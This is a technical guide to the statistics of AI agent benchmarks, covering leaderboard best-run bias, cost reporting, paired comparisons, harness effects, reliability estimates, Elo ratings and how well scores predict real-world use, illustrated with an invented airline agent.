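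### How the AgentBeats query ranks agents

The AgentBeats tutorial gives people who write assessors a ready-made query for ranking agents and tells them there is "no need to read it". The query keeps only each agent's best run and breaks ties by shortest time.

Suppose the erratic agent's developer submits five runs of 50 tasks. The best of the five will score about 68% on average, eight points above the agent's true success rate. With ten runs, the best would average about 71%. The steady agent's best of five averages only about 65%, because its score varies less between runs on the same tasks. The leaderboard would usually put the erratic agent first, even though both agents have the same average and the steady one would serve the airline's customers better.

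The "# Tasks" column makes the problem harder to notice because it adds up the tasks from all of an agent's runs. The table would show 250 tasks beside a score that came from 50. A reader who used 250 in the formula would calculate a standard error of about 3 points instead of 6.9, and the score itself would already be too high.

The query also doesn't check that the runs have the same number of tasks. A run that passed all three of its tasks would rank above one that passed 45 out of 50, unless the assessor's author refused to merge the shorter run.

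The tutorial's other example, for debates, counts every submission but ranks agents by total wins, so an agent with 10 wins and 30 losses would rank above one with 9 wins and no losses. To fix this, the author would have to rank agents by win rate and require a minimum number of debates. Authors can replace either query, so these faults affect only leaderboards that copy the examples unchanged.

### Three remedies for best-run bias

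One remedy is for the submitter to declare before a run starts that it will count, and to publish the score whatever it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a broader practice, preregistration, in which testers document and approve their experiments before starting them. A declared run has no best-run bias, but its standard error is still 6.9 points, so bad luck may leave an agent with a low score.

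The leaderboard can instead show the mean of all runs. Averaging five runs reduces the erratic agent's standard error from 6.9 points to 3.1. But the submitter has to fix the number of runs in advance. For example, a developer who stops if the first run scores above 60%, and otherwise runs the test once more and averages the two, will gain about 1.4 points on average. The mean should also include only runs of the same version of the agent, because a faulty early version would lower the repaired version's score.

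A cap on submissions is the simplest rule to enforce, but it reduces the bias without eliminating it. With a cap of two runs, the erratic agent's expected best result is still 64%. The AgentBeats query groups runs by the agent's identifier, so a developer might avoid a cap by registering the same agent again.

The best rule for most leaderboards is to declare a fixed number of runs for each version and publish their mean. A leaderboard with expensive tasks may have to accept one declared run and a wide uncertainty interval.

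These rules don't prevent a developer from tuning an agent on the test's own tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends separate tasks for tuning and for the final score. It suggests reserving 20–30% for the final score as a rule of thumb, but considers the absolute number of tasks more important. A 50-task benchmark would then have only 10 to 15 tasks for the final score, and the standard error for an agent with a 60% success rate would be 13 to 15 points. A benchmark this small would need new tasks for the final test.

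### Reporting cost beside accuracy

In HAL's 2025 comparison on ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 solved 30% of tasks and o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Suppose GPT-5 costs $1 per task and o4-mini costs 20 cents. On 100 tasks, GPT-5 would solve 30 for $100, or $3.33 per solved task, and o4-mini would solve 27 for $20, or 74 cents per solved task. The three extra solutions would cost $80, or about $27 each, so GPT-5 is worth paying for only if a solved task is worth more than $27 to the buyer.

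Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Both o4-mini and GPT-5 could be on the frontier, since o4-mini is cheaper and GPT-5 is more accurate. An agent that cost more than GPT-5 and scored 28% would not be on it.

A model's token price is a poor guide to what an agent will cost. *AstaBench* compared models in ReAct, a simple agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Two models had token prices 3 to 25 times lower than stronger models, but they often took more steps or got stuck in loops, so the agent could cost twice as much and score lower. Paying for more reasoning doesn't always help either. In HAL's tests, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons.

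The harness also affects the cost. Batzner and colleagues found that the Codex and OpenClaw harnesses had the same accuracy on the benchmark CocoaBench when both ran GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code cost less than the benchmark's own harness with both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it raised accuracy with one model and lowered it with the other.

Prices change, so a dollar figure needs a date. HAL's costs use prices from 24 September 2025. *AstaBench* calculates every agent's cost from one saved price list, and its maintainers recalculate all the costs when they update the list. Its figures include the discount for reusing text that a provider has already processed, but not discounts for accepting slower service. If the tester publishes each model's token counts, with separate counts for input, output and reused text, a reader can repeat the calculation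 with current prices.

The report should also state which costs it includes. An agent's reported cost may exclude the cost of the simulated customer, the model judge and any attempts the runner repeated. On AgentBeats, the submitter would have to supply the assessee's costs, so the leaderboard should label them as self-reported.

### Labels for openness and tools

*AstaBench* gives its classes of openness these four labels.

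| Openness label | What outsiders can use | What they can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Open source, open weights | The code and the model | The whole run |
| Open source, closed weights | The code, with a commercial model | The run, while the provider offers the same model |
| Closed source, API available | A network connection that programs can call | New attempts, while the same version is online |
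| Closed, user interface only | A website or app | Attempts through the website or app, while the same version is online |

A separate label describes the agent's tools. "Standard" means the agent used only the tools supplied with the benchmark. "Custom interface" means it used the supplied search service but may have added its own tools. "Fully custom" means it didn't use the supplied search service.

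These labels can change how readers interpret a ranking. *AstaBench*'s best agent, Asta v0, scored 53.0%, and a ReAct agent with GPT-5 came second with 44.0%. Asta v0 used fully custom tools, while the ReAct agent used the standard ones. Someone choosing a research assistant may only care that Asta v0 scored higher, but a researcher can't attribute the nine-point lead to better planning or reasoning, because some of it may come from the tools.

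### What a closed product can disclose

A company can keep its prompts and code secret and still publish most of a useful record. It can state the product's version, the date, the limits, the kinds of tools it used and the price a customer would pay. It can also publish a digest of the container image, which is a short code calculated from the image's contents. If a dispute arises, an auditor can recalculate the digest and confirm that the company has supplied the version it tested.

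A digest doesn't cover a model that the product calls over the network. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without changing its name or telling customers, and that services offering models from many developers may supply a compressed version by default. The company should use a dated version of the model where one exists, and say so where none does. *AstaBench* marks results from models without a dated version.

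When a closed agent changes or disappears, saved answers are the only way to check its old score. *AstaBench* keeps the answers that closed agents gave in its experiments. Other people can rescore those answers, but they can't test the old version on new questions.

Some details are safe to share with an auditor but not with the public. ISED distinguishes between what testers should tell the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. An airline could let an auditor read its prompts under a confidentiality agreement and publish the auditor's conclusion. The public record should list what the company withheld and who has seen it, so readers don't mistake a secret setting for a default one.

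### A completed record

The record below describes an invented test of the airline company's agent. The standard error comes from the spread of the 50 task averages, so it applies to new tasks of the same kind.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how often the agent changes bookings correctly without staff |
| Agent | Rebooker 3.2, with the company's own harness; image digest published |
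| Model | Example-4, version of 14 September 2026, from its developer's own service; medium reasoning effort |
| Assessor | Airline assessor 1.4.0, task set 2.1; code version and digest published |
| Simulated customer | GPT-4o mini, temperature 0 |
| Protocols | A2A 1.0; MCP release of 28 July 2026 |
| Tools and network | Three booking tools from the assessor and the agent's own policy search; no other web access |
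| Limits | 200 steps and 15 minutes per attempt; 2 processors; 4 GB of memory reserved, 12 GB maximum |
| Attempts | 50 tasks, four attempts each; declared on 9 November 2026 as the only official run of version 3.2 |
| Average success | 120 of 200 attempts, or 60%; standard error 5.8 points; 95% interval 49% to 71% |
| pass@4 and pass^4 | 78% (39 tasks passed at least once) and 40% (20 tasks passed every time) |
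| Agent failures | 80: 34 wrong or missing bookings, 18 charges before consent, 12 cases of wrong information, 9 timeouts or step limits, 7 changes to unrelated records |
| Infrastructure failures | 5 provider outages; the runner repeated these attempts |
| Cost | $84 for the agent and $12 for the simulated customer, at prices of 10 November 2026; excludes the 5 interrupted attempts; agent's cost self-reported |
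| Date and tester | 10–11 November 2026; run by the company that built the agent, on GitHub's machines |
| Outside check | The assessor's author compared the workflow with the original and reran five tasks |
| Labels | Closed source, API available; custom interface |
| Withheld | Prompts and harness code; no outside auditor has seen them |
| Trajectories | All 205, in the leaderboard's public repository, with model judge logs; the agent's internal steps omitted |

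The agent cost 70 cents per successful attempt ($84 for 120 successes). A buyer might still reject it because it made 18 charges before getting consent, in 9% of attempts. When Princeton University researchers tested models on τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The researchers found them only by analysing the transcripts.

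## Comparing agents

The gap between two agents' scores has a standard error of its own, which depends on whether the agents attempted the same tasks.

### Two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the airline is choosing between agents A and B, and each attempts the same 200 tasks once.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 100 | 20 |
| **A fails** | 10 | 70 |

A passes 60% of the tasks and B passes 55%. The 170 tasks on which they had the same result tell the airline nothing about which is better. A's lead comes entirely from the 20 tasks that only A solved, minus the 10 that only B solved, so it is 10/200, or 5 percentage points. If A alone solves a tasks, B alone solves b, and there are N tasks in all, then:

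standard error of the lead = √(a + b − (a − b)²/N) / N

The standard error here is √29.5 / 200, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from about −0.3 to 10.3 points. A is probably better, but the interval just includes zero, so a tie is still possible.

Assessors can answer the same question without the formula by using McNemar's test. If the agents were equally good, each of the 30 tasks that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about 10% of the time. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where one method alone solves eight and the other alone solves one. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so those 20 problems are stronger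 evidence of a difference than the airline's 200.

### Why pairing narrows the interval

If B had attempted a different 200 tasks and still passed 55%, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200), or 4.9 points, and the interval would run from −4.7 to 14.7. This interval is wider because one agent might have received easier tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, a hard task usually lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. Without pairing, the airline would need about 660 tasks per agent to get an interval as narrow as the one it got from 200.

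As with a single score, the uncertainty comes partly from the choice of tasks and partly from differences between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Pairing can remove much of the data noise but none of the prediction noise, which the tester can reduce by repeating attempts. If prediction noise caused two thirds of the variance in A's lead, having each agent attempt every task four times instead of once would halve the variance, and a lead of 5 points would have an interval from 1.2 to 8.8.

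The airline can't calculate the paired interval from the totals alone. A could also reach 60% and B 55% if A solved 55 tasks that B failed and B solved 45 that A failed. The lead would still be 5 points, but the interval would run from −4.8 to 14.8, no narrower than without pairing. Readers therefore can't compare a leaderboard's entries properly unless it publishes each agent's result on every task.

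A large gap in overall scores can also disappear when agents are compared on the same tasks. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tested three research agents. Graders accepted 21.4% of the reports from Google's Gemini, compared with 9.5% each from OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude. On the 70 prompts for which all three agents had a grade, no two agents differed detectably, and the prompts that only one agent in a pair passed were split evenly between the two. Much of Gemini's lead may therefore have come from prompts that the other agents' results didn't cover.

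Comparing more agents increases the chance of a false result. If ten agents were equally good and a tester compared all 45 pairs using a 5% significance threshold, about two pairs would, on average, appear to differ by chance. A correction such as Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, reduces this risk.

### When a different harness changes the order

The airline's comparison covers two complete agents. Ranking models on a leaderboard is a broader claim, because readers will expect the order to hold when they put the models in their own harnesses.

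*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from HAL, Princeton's leaderboard, on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. With a general-purpose harness instead of a specialised coding one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in either harness, but o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Changing the harness can change the models' order only if it affects some models' scores more than others, which statisticians call an interaction.

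*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether a harness's effect depends on the model, using four models, five harnesses and 156 cases about banking rules. The model qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four in a harness with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant in one where it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The evidence is only suggestive, because differences as large as those in the whole test would occur about 7% of the time even if harnesses affected all the models alike.

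Rankings also changed in other tests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third, but some models were separated by only one task. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could reverse the order of models within a benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations on three benchmarks. The best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied between benchmarks, but Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three.

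The choice of harness can also have little effect on success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared coding harnesses on the same tasks with the same model. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero. However, one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, so for some buyers the choice of harness will affect cost more than the success rate.

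### How generalizability theory measures a ranking

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much rankings depend on harnesses and tasks. They used 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from Harbor-Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks. Their method, generalizability theory, comes from early-1970s research on testing people. For example, an exam mark depends on the pupil, the questions and the examiner. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, and to predict how much more reliable the exam would be with more questions or examiners.

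For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with t tasks and h harnesses, the formula is:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model–task)/t + V(model–harness)/h + V(residual)/(t × h)]

Each V is a variance, which measures how widely results spread for one reason.

| Variance | What causes it | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models do better across tasks and harnesses | Nothing, because this is what the ranking should show |
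| Model–task | Some models are unusually good or bad at particular tasks | More tasks |
| Model–harness | Some models suit particular harnesses | More harnesses |
| Residual | Chance, and any effect specific to one model, task and harness together | More tasks or more harnesses |

The formula leaves out the overall difficulty of the tasks and quality of the harnesses. These raise or lower every model's score together, so they don't affect the ranking if every model attempts the same tasks in the same harnesses.

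Suppose the variance is 1 for models, 1 for model–task interaction, 0.5 for model–harness interaction and 3.29 for the residual. Fifty tasks in one harness give a reliability of:

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/50) = 0.63

Reliability is the square of the correlation between the measured scores and the scores the models would get with unlimited tasks and harnesses. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, reliability also determines the chance that the test ranks two randomly chosen models correctly.

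| Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per model | Reliability | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 | 80% |
| 12 | 4 | 48 | 0.78 | 85% |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 | 88% |

With one harness, the reliability can't exceed 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the 0.5 for model–harness interaction. Running 12 tasks in each of four harnesses gives a better ranking than running 200 tasks in one, with about a quarter of the attempts. But the tester would have to set up three more harnesses, which could cost more than running the extra attempts.

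### Ranking models and ranking complete agents

A buyer who will use a model in a particular harness can treat the harness's contribution as part of what the test should measure. The variances for harnesses and for model–harness interaction then move to the numerator of the formula. If harnesses have a variance of 0.5 and harness–task interaction has a variance of 1, the signal is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the noise from 50 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50, or about 0.11. The reliability is 0.95, compared with 0.63 when the same benchmark was used to rank models.

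Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast in HAL's data. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Complete agents | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
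| τ-bench (airline) | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

CORE-Bench Hard ranks models most reliably even though it has only 45 tasks, while Online-Mind2Web has 300 and ranks them least reliably. Unlimited tasks would raise any benchmark's reliability by at most 0.10, and Online-Mind2Web's by almost nothing. A team with money for more attempts on Online-Mind2Web would do better to spend it on more harnesses.

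Rankings can be reliable even when scores are not, because a harder set of tasks can lower every score without changing the order. Hardy and colleagues found that models' absolute scores were less reliable than their rankings on all nine HAL benchmarks, and that the scores' reliability was close to zero on several.

### What pooling benchmarks adds

Some models are good at one kind of work, such as repairing software, but not at others. Adding more tasks of that kind only confirms their advantage, so a ranking of general ability is better when the tasks are spread over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total number of tasks over HAL's nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

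Their variance estimates show where the gain comes from. The variance is about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model–benchmark interaction, 0.13 for model–harness interaction and 0.30 for the interaction of all three. With one harness and unlimited tasks from one benchmark, the reliability would be:

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the reliability to 0.76. The 0.13 stays the same, because adding benchmarks doesn't show how the models would do in another harness.

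Pooling can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on average. But the same model came first only 83% of the time, and models moved about four places on average. A sample that small can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably identify the best model when the top few are close.

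Pooled reliability depends on which benchmarks are included as well as how many. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered it more than removing any other benchmark, because CORE-Bench Hard separates the models most clearly.

### What the reliability estimates assume

The model treats tasks, harnesses and benchmarks as random samples from larger groups, with independent effects that follow normal distributions. But developers often build a harness for a particular benchmark, so the harnesses in HAL are hardly a random sample of those a buyer might use. The calculations use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, instead of percentages. The residual of 3.29 comes from this scale rather than from repeated runs, which HAL rarely has.

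Reliability also depends on which models are ranked. A benchmark that easily separates weak models from strong ones may fail to separate strong models from each other. The HAL figures therefore describe one group of models, and Hardy and colleagues recommend re-estimating reliability as new models arrive.

The biggest weakness is that each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses in the data appear on only one benchmark each. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses, so the estimate of how rankings there vary between harnesses must rely heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

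Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the order of the models. The estimate was 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). The true agreement on Online-Mind2Web could therefore be anywhere from almost nil to moderate. Still, the two intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that harnesses matter more on some benchmarks than on others.

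Hardy and colleagues list three harnesses for τ-bench, including the one whose results Kapoor and colleagues discarded because its worked examples contained benchmark tasks. If the data include those results, this leak may have caused some of the apparent model–harness interaction.

### Missing combinations and merged indices

Agent tests are expensive, so most leaderboards have gaps. Only nine of the 54 models in Hardy's HAL data attempted every benchmark, counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. A simple average can then rank a model higher because it skipped hard tests. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one, while model B scores 75% on the easy one and skips the hard one. B's average is 75% and A's is 60%, although A did better on the only benchmark both attempted.

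A merged index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit all the available scores. In the simplest version, the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. On the easy benchmark, A's odds are 4 to 1 and B's are 3 to 1, so B's odds are three quarters of A's. Under this model, the same ratio holds on the hard benchmark, where A's odds are 2 to 3, so B's would be 1 to 2, or a score of 33%. That makes B's estimated average 54%, below A's 60%.

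The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses this approach to put many models on one scale. It also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The index can include a new model that hasn't yet been run on every benchmark, and it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

Such comparisons need models to be linked by shared benchmarks, directly or through other models. If models A and B have no benchmark in common but model C attempted both of their benchmarks, C's results show which was harder. Without such a link, the index can't separate a model's ability from a benchmark's difficulty. HAL's data are connected because nine models attempted all nine benchmarks and one harness ran on eight of them.

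An index with one ability per model also assumes that better models are better at everything. Some of HAL's results fit this assumption poorly. Model rankings on ScienceAgentBench and τ-bench agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.59. But the correlation between AssistantBench and SWE-bench Verified Mini was −0.40, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Coding scores are therefore a better first guide than the index when choosing a model for software repair.

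An index also has the harness problem if it combines one model's score in its developer's own product with another's in a basic harness. Hardy and colleagues separated model effects from harness effects before ranking the models. Their ranking had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with the models' results on four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by average HAL score. Three of the four comparisons used only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

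### Why win counts depend on opponents

In a debate or a game, an agent's result depends on its opponent as well as its own ability. The sample debate leaderboard in the AgentBeats tutorial ranks agents by total wins, regardless of whom they beat. If it used win rate instead, an agent could still rise by choosing weak opponents.

Suppose agent A beats a weak agent, W, in nine of ten debates and loses six of ten to agent B, which has debated nobody else. A has 13 wins from 20 debates, or 65%, and B has 6 from 10, or 60%. A therefore ranks above B on both wins and win rate, even though B beat A in most of their debates.

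The tutorial's query also adds together an agent's debates for and against the motion. If a motion is easier to defend than to attack, an agent that usually defends it has an advantage. The assessor's author can prevent this by making every pair debate each motion twice, swapping sides the second time.

### What rating models add

A rating model estimates a strength for every agent from all the contests at once. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of one agent beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is:

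chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives the stronger side a 91% chance. In the debate example, A wins nine in ten debates against W, which puts A about 382 points above W. B wins six in ten against A, which puts B about 70 points above A and therefore first. The model also predicts that B would beat W 93% of the time, although they have never debated each other.

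Ratings, like pass rates, should be reported with their uncertainty. If A and B were equally good, B would still win at least six of their ten debates 38% of the time, so its lead over A is weak evidence that it is better.

### CodeClash: eight models in six contests

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) had eight models write programs that competed in six games, including poker and Core War, in which small programs try to disable each other in shared memory. All the models used the same simple harness. In each tournament, two models played 15 rounds and could revise their code before each one. Every pair played ten tournaments per game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments.

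Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the tournament results together and converted the strengths to Elo ratings. Updating the ratings after each result instead would make the final ratings depend on the order of the results. The table shows the top three models, with the standard error of each rating.

| Model | All six games | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 ± 18 | 1641 ± 73 | 1248 ± 44 |
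| GPT-5 | 1360 ± 17 | 1199 ± 43 | 1599 ± 64 |
| o3 | 1343 ± 17 | 1348 ± 47 | 1277 ± 46 |

Overall, Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 29 points, which gives it a 54% chance of winning a tournament. But the ratings imply that it would beat GPT-5 93% of the time at Core War and lose to it 88% of the time at poker, so which model comes first depends on the choice of games. Without Core War, GPT-5's ratings average 1432 across the other five games and Sonnet 4.5's average 1382.

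Yang and colleagues tested the overall ranking by resampling the tournaments 1,000 times. About 98% of pairs kept their order, but the top model stayed first in only 90% of the samples. The first figure is higher because most pairs are far apart, so it is a poor guide to the close contest at the top.

The ratings are based on tournaments instead of rounds because rounds within a tournament aren't independent. Each model keeps its code from one round to the next, so a model that falls behind tends to stay behind. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Treating all 25,200 rounds as independent would make the ratings look far more certain than they are.

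Every pair of models in CodeClash played the same number of times, so ranking them by total wins would give the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. The fit also estimates the size of the gaps between models and the uncertainty in those gaps. On a leaderboard like the AgentBeats debate example, agents may face different opponents a different number of times, so a rating model can also produce a different order from total wins.

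### Where rating models fail

The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a single strength, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It may rate all three equally and predict even contests between them. A leaderboard should therefore publish the results for each pair alongside the ratings.

Contests with more than two players need a different model. For six-player Core War, Yang and colleagues used TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, then updates both according to the finishing order. The ranking matched the two-player one except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swapped places. The gap between them was smaller than its uncertainty in the two-player game and about equal to it in the six-player game, so the swap may be due to chance.

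Ratings are also relative to the group. CodeClash sets the average rating at 1200, so if a very weak ninth model joined, the other eight would all gain points without having improved. Ratings from different leaderboards, or from different dates on the same one, are comparable only if some unchanged agents appear in both and the operator fixes the scale to them. A high rating also doesn't mean an agent is good by any outside standard. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating in CodeClash, but it didn't win a single round against a program written by a human expert.

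## Judging what a score says about performance in use

An airline may read that an agent passed 60% of a benchmark's tasks and want to know how it will treat the airline's own customers. The airline then has to make at least two inferences, first that the agent can change bookings under a written policy because it passed these tasks, and second that it will do so for the airline's customers, in the airline's systems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds a third inference, from being capable to being safe to deploy.

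| Inference | What can break it | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tasks, so has the ability | Unearned passes, faulty tasks or grading | Trajectories, checked answers, results on new tasks of the same kind |
| Has the ability, so will work here | Different customers, tools, policies or time limits | Tests on the buyer's own requests, trials with real users |
| Works here, so is safe to deploy | Rare but costly errors behind a good average | Failures sorted by severity, a trial with restricted permissions |

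Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusions drawn from it. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) recommend three ideas from established measurement science. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, content validity if it covers all of that ability, and predictive validity if it forecasts real-world performance. A careful reader of the tasks and trajectories can judge the first two, but judging the third requires field results to compare with the scores.

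### The airline tasks in τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues tried these inferences on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using logs from 13 models in a simple harness. Model judges looked for attempts the benchmark had graded wrongly, and the team then checked each task by hand. Half the tasks had errors. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

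Removing those 25 tasks raised the models' average pass^5 (success on all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, because the search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed and so was more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

The second inference depends on how customers behave. Some real passengers will argue for a refund that the policy forbids, and the simulated customer does the same in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That ratio is rough because there were only 13 tasks and a model judged the results.

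A different mix of customers can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A passes 80% of ordinary requests and 40% of requests where the customer argues, while agent B passes 68% and 64%. A has the higher overall score until customers argue in more than a third of requests, when B overtakes it.

| Share of customers who argue | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 67% |
| 50% | 60% | 66% |

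B is the better choice when more than a third of customers argue. A buyer that knows the share of its customers who argue can make this calculation if the leaderboard publishes results for each task.

### The claim of production-level performance

AgentBeats claims in its documentation that AAA "directly reflects production-level performance". The claim is most convincing for a company that already has a working agent, because the company can test the same models, prompts and control loop that its customers use instead of rebuilding the agent inside a fixed harness. The agent needs to support A2A only once, as Ni and colleagues point out, so it is practical to test every release.

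This removes one important difference between the test and real use, but others remain.

| | In the test | In use | How the airline can narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 requests, each with a known right answer | Cancelled flights, group bookings, requests the policy doesn't cover | Sample its own past requests |
| Users | A language model with a brief | People who may be vague, rushed or angry | Have people attempt some of the tasks |
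| Permissions | Three tools on a test database | Access to payments and passenger records | Give the agent its real permissions on a copy of the system |
| Data | A few tidy records | Millions of records, some wrong or duplicated | Copy real records and replace the personal details |
| Stakes | A wrong charge lowers the score | A wrong charge takes a customer's money | Weight failures by their cost |

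Even the agent may differ slightly between the test and actual use, because in the test it has to use the assessor's tools and policy. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that a score from one configuration may not predict another user's results.

AgentBeats hasn't closed these gaps with field evidence. The coding study by Liu and colleagues tests whether AgentBeats agrees with published scores, but not whether those scores predict results at work. *Position*, the project's ICML paper, makes the more modest claim that AAA is "production-aligned". Tabassi and Krishnan, who co-wrote the AgentBeats paper, report with their workshop colleagues that benchmarks can't replace pilots and monitored trials with real users.

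### Replacing simulated customers with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much an agent's score depends on who plays the user. They kept τ-bench's scoring rule and the same GPT-5.2 agent throughout. When 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. The team also tried 31 simulators, and the agent did better with most of the general-purpose ones, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

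The simulators were more cooperative than people and volunteered more information. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. The team rewrote another simulator's prompt to make it behave more like the participants, but its overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

The participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded. They were satisfied with 67% of the conversations that passed τ-bench and 70.6% of those that failed. If "success" has the same meaning in both figures, the participants' judgments differed from τ-bench's scores in 47% of the conversations, although the overall success rates were similar (68% according to the participants and 64% according to τ-bench). Neither standard is perfect, because a customer may welcome a refund that the agent should have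 refused, and this version of τ-bench contains known errors. An airline would need to measure both satisfaction and compliance with its policy.

Results can also differ between groups of customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to each attempt four retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

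With the American participants, the agent passed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer. Chance explains part of this, because the team classified each task from only five simulated runs. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

### Code that passes the tests but not a review

Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. The evidence comes from four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, who reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

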